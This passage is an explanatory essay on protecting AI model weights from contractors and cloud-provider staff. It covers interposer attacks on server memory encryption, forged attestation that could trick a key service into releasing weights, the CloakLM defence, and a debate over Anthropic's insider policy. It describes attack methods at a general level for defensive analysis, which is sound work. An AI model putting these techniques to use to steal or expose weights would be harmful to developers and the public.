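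Okta could give its contractors a narrow program because they handled routine questions. AI companies often call in outsiders when the ordinary tools have failed, which makes access harder to limit. A vendor's engineer looking for a fault deep inside a GPU may need far more access than the staff who called for help. Clearing the weights from the host beforehand, as for an escorted visit, would also protect the model if someone else controlled the engineer's laptop.

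### A fair comparison

To find out whether contractors are a weaker point, researchers would have to compare them with employees who do the same job with the same tools, counting incidents per thousand people with access per year. A company that uses both its own support staff and an outside firm could calculate these rates from its personnel and security records. Few companies have enough incidents to draw a conclusion alone, so they would need to pool their records, perhaps through Verizon, which already collects data from almost a hundred organisations.

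A security team could get an answer sooner by making the same fake help-desk calls to employees and contractors and comparing what share of each group fell for them. If 5% of employees and 10% of contractors did, the team would need to call about 435 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A large call centre has that many staff, but the repair team for a fleet of inference hosts does not.

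Bribery is harder to test, because offering fake bribes to staff would damage trust and might break the law. Companies could reward anyone who reports a bribe offer and compare the number of reports from each group. But a low number could mean either that criminals had left the group alone or that its members hadn't reported offers.

Some of the companies in the board's review ended their outsourcing contracts and brought the work in-house. Comparing their records from before and after could show whether employing staff directly makes a difference, but only if the companies kept the same tools and computers. Okta dropped Sitel, took control of contractors' devices and restricted its support program at about the same time, so it would be unclear which change caused any improvement there.

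## Can a cloud provider's own staff be kept from the weights?

Okta could drop its support contractor Sitel, but an AI developer can't easily do without the companies that own its servers. Jang writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company with partnerships at all three major cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft). Technicians at cloud providers can open the servers, and administrators manage the software that the developer's virtual machines run on. Jang argues that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs it.

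Confidential computing, which hides a program's memory from the host, should keep the provider's staff from reading the weights. NVIDIA describes its version as a way to run models "without exposing their data or weights to the host environment". But the GPU's protection relies partly on the server's main processor, which has to encrypt everything it stores in main memory. In 2025, two research groups got around that encryption with equipment that a technician could afford.

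### Cheap attacks on protected memory

A server's main memory is on removable modules that plug into slots on the main board. Researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot, where it could record or alter the data passing between the module and the processor.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to the way server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical both times. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still use these repetitions to gradually work out which encrypted value stands for which piece of data. Intel's older protection for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so it resisted this kind of attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers adopted the newer method when they wanted to protect up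 to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. An AI server running a large model needs the larger amount.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Processors affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel's third-generation Xeon | The key that signs attestation reports for SGX, Intel's older system for protecting single programs |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
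| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5, all with the newer DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, could build its interposer from second-hand electronics. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which would have deterred most lone employees but not a foreign state. Members of the team then developed TEE.fail.

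Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. In its announcement, KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as one way an attacker might get to the main board, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

An administrator may not need physical access to a server to attack it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovered the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key. Milan is an older generation, and a developer can configure its key service to reject those chips.

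### From the processor to the GPU

None of these attacks reads a model out of a GPU. GPU memory is inside the chip package, so there is no slot for an interposer. The danger to the weights comes from attestation, because a developer's key service releases the decryption key to any machine whose signed reports look right.

Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had passed Intel's checks. With that key they could sign reports describing a protected machine that did not exist. They could also present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU programs without protection while passing both the Intel and NVIDIA checks. If a cloud provider's employee did the same to an AI developer, the key service might release the decryption key and record an ordinary start-up.

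The underlying problem, according to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is that the newer Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. A stronger GPU would block the host's access itself, decrypt data only internally, and resist tampering with the parts where data is unencrypted. The draft also warns of composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to leak data that no single one would reveal. It mentions Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor. Chip makers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

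Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does, unlike the older H100. Jain and colleagues say that neither does. The 2025 paper includes no test of its claim because no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in protected mode. The answer matters most for attackers who can probe inside a chip package, which is far harder than fitting a board under a memory module.

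### The chip makers' answer

Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the day the attack became public. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has also indicated that no update to the processor's built-in code could change how it encrypts memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Existing servers will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as companies use them.

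The chip makers never promised to stop someone with a device on the main board. They expected the data centre's operator to provide physical security. That arrangement is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider and fears hackers. It is much less useful to a developer worried about the provider's own staff, because the hardware that is supposed to protect the weights from the operator depends on the operator for its physical security.

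*TEE Anchor* rightly points out that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack this way, because the attacker has to install something on them. Guards can keep out strangers, but a technician who replaces faulty memory modules has a legitimate reason to open the server.

The TEE.fail attack required a modified operating system on the server as well as the interposer, so a technician with no login would need an administrator's help. Suppose a site has 100 technicians and 50 administrators, and each has the same invented one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the model. The chance that at least one of the 150 is willing is about 14%, but the chance that each group includes at least one willing person is only about 0.5%. A provider gets this benefit only if it keeps the two jobs separate.

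The developer also has to keep track of its processors. A thief who took a server away could install any operating system and take as long as necessary to extract the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues suggest letting users list the individual processors they know to be in secure places, so that a key from any other chip is useless. Apple's ledger of the hardware it uses in Google's data centres could serve a similar purpose. A list would not protect against someone who attacked a listed server without moving it. The developer could remove a processor from the list whenever somebody opened the server's case, but technicians open cases often, and inspectors can't confirm that a processor is safe if the attack leaves no trace.

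### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a system published in June 2026, to make a stolen copy of the GPU's memory useless to the thief.

A raw copy of GPU memory is normally easy to interpret because serving software stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken blocks. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters each one across the memory in two-megabyte pieces, which it can reshuffle while the model is running. The GPU's address tables record where each piece is, so the serving program works as before. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity on the connection between the host and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy the memory over that connection.

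The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On the smallest model, a version of Llama, it cut the share of memory in unbroken blocks from 91% to about 2%. They then tried to steal the models themselves, with the advantage of knowing the model's architecture and having one correct answer to check their work against. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

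CloakLM was tested only in simulation against a second attack, in which a thief records the traffic between the host and the GPU as the model loads. The target was a small model that sorts inputs into two categories. Without protection, the thief's copy was exact and about 90% accurate. After CloakLM shuffled the layers, the copy's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

CloakLM didn't measurably slow the models' answers when it reshuffled the memory every 1,000 steps or less often. The extra traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4 Pro would take an extra 16 minutes to load, compared with a normal start-up of under two minutes on NVIDIA's fastest loader. An on-call team that relies on restarts would probably turn off the extra traffic and keep the shuffling, which works without it.

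The results show that CloakLM defeats attempts to reassemble a model by trying different orders for large blocks, but they don't rule out a better method. Jain and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and describe their aim as making theft more expensive rather than impossible.

A bigger limitation for this question, which the researchers acknowledge, is that CloakLM doesn't work against someone who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor. A cloud provider's administrators usually do, so they could find the pieces or interfere with the program that uses them. CloakLM is more useful against a technician who has a probe but no login, or a customer who finds a way to read another customer's GPU.

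The next table compares the two defences on current hardware. Its entries are judgements based on these experiments, since nobody has tested all the combinations.

| Who wants the weights | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator working remotely | Should stop them unless the software or firmware has a flaw | Little help |
| A technician with a probe and no login | Hard to defeat without an administrator's help | Makes a copy of GPU memory much harder to use |
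| A technician and an administrator working together | Probably not enough on the processors that researchers have broken | Little help |

### Habryka's complaint about Anthropic

A cloud provider could simply order a technician and an administrator to work together. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, raised this possibility there in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy.

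The argument concerned version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions the company would take as its models became more capable. For models that needed the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". The promise excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, about ten other groups of similar ability, and sophisticated insiders, defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

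Habryka inferred that the weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres, because customers could use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds in many regions. If a senior executive at one of the three providers ordered a team to steal the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access and could alter the records of who had been near the machines. He thought a competent team would succeed without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic couldn't keep its promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage, which would include such a theft.

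His evidence for the team's success was fairly indirect. He cited Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for confidential computing, and inferred from its recommendations that existing data centres did not meet them. This is weak evidence, because a company can recommend a precaution that its suppliers already take. Stronger evidence comes from the TEE.fail attack, which became public the month before his post, and from Jain and colleagues' observation that most AI services run without confidential computing.

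Another participant in the discussion answered that Amazon's Nitro servers give staff no way to log in and read customers' data, citing NCC Group's review. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of success. NCC's review doesn't address that point because it excluded physical security.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the complaint.

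Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover the scenario. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Insiders pose much the same security problem whether they work for Anthropic or Amazon. For models at this level, he was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he did not think a cloud provider's executives added much to that risk.

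Habryka thought that "insider" could only mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. Otherwise, he argued, Anthropic could send its weights to the head of a rival company, call that person an insider, and still comply with the policy. He said he had discussed the wording with 5 to 15 people, and that nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. He chose those people himself, so this isn't a fair survey. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him.

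Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people counted as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no total, but thought that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic. He doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

The policy referred to access to *systems that process* model weights, and a data-centre technician has that access. But Karnofsky had been thinking of people with permission to access *the weights themselves*, and he admitted that he didn't know why the policy used the broader phrase. Habryka then lowered his estimate to hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of outsiders with both a motive and an opportunity.

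Karnofsky then said he counted a partner's staff among the attackers Anthropic promises to resist, if they can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. This promise is much stronger than his first reply suggested. It would cover a technician with an interposer, and most of the argument about definitions would become an argument about whether the protection works. Karnofsky's impression was that it works, though he said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought it probably doesn't work.

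### How likely is theft by a cloud provider?

Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of the theft, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told him on Twitter that the chance of Microsoft having such a team for use against its own American customers was about zero. He argued that it would be a serious crime and that the damage to Microsoft if it was caught would far exceed any benefit. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller benefit.

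He also gave an example in which theft might pay. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude raises the chance of that by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the theft is worthwhile only if being caught would cost the company less than 30% of its value, even ignoring the risk of prison. This would still be a terrible bet for most executives, although the calculation would change if a single model came to be worth much more.

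A more ordinary danger is that an outsider takes over the account of someone with access, as hackers did at Twitter in 2020. One commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals while excluding so many insiders from the threats it protects against, since criminals usually get in by hacking an insider. This objection seems stronger than Habryka's because it doesn't depend on a conspiracy among executives. It also means that the number of people with access matters even if all of them are honest.

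Version 2.2 of the policy dates from May 2025, and Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a definition of an insider should therefore use the policy now in force. The cautious statements in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports are about how well it protects the weights, not whether a provider's technician is an insider.

### Evidence that would settle both questions

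Habryka claimed that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could read the weights. Anthropic and a cloud provider could test this by loading a worthless model of the same size onto an ordinary production server and hiring an outside team to try to copy it. The team would first have only an administrator's permissions, then only a technician's access to the hardware, and finally both. The testers would record whether the team copied the model, how long it took, and whether the provider's security staff noticed.

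No published experiment comes close to this test. TEE.fail demonstrated forged attestation reports but not the theft of a large model from a cloud provider's server, and Jain and colleagues tested much smaller models on GPUs outside protected mode. If the hired team succeeded, the provider would know which protection had failed. If it didn't, a state with more time and money might still succeed, so the failure would be better evidence of security against dishonest employees than against foreign intelligence agencies.

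Better hardware could change the answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all computation on them, and accept only a few fixed commands. Technicians could replace a faulty module but not look inside it, so the manufacturer would have to build in every measurement they might need. Until such a device exists, a developer can at least ask its cloud provider which processors the servers use and whether one person can both administer a host and open its case.

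Resolving the argument about promises would take less research. Anthropic could state whether its commitments cover people at a cloud provider who can touch or administer a host but have no permission to see the weights. It could also publish how many people, across all its providers combined, have permission to access the weights, how many can administer the hosts, and how many can physically reach them. An independent auditor could check these totals without naming any partner, which would respect the confidentiality Clinton mentioned. Habryka offered to bet on how a neutral judge would read the old policy, but a ruling on the word "insider" would not show how many people can open the servers.
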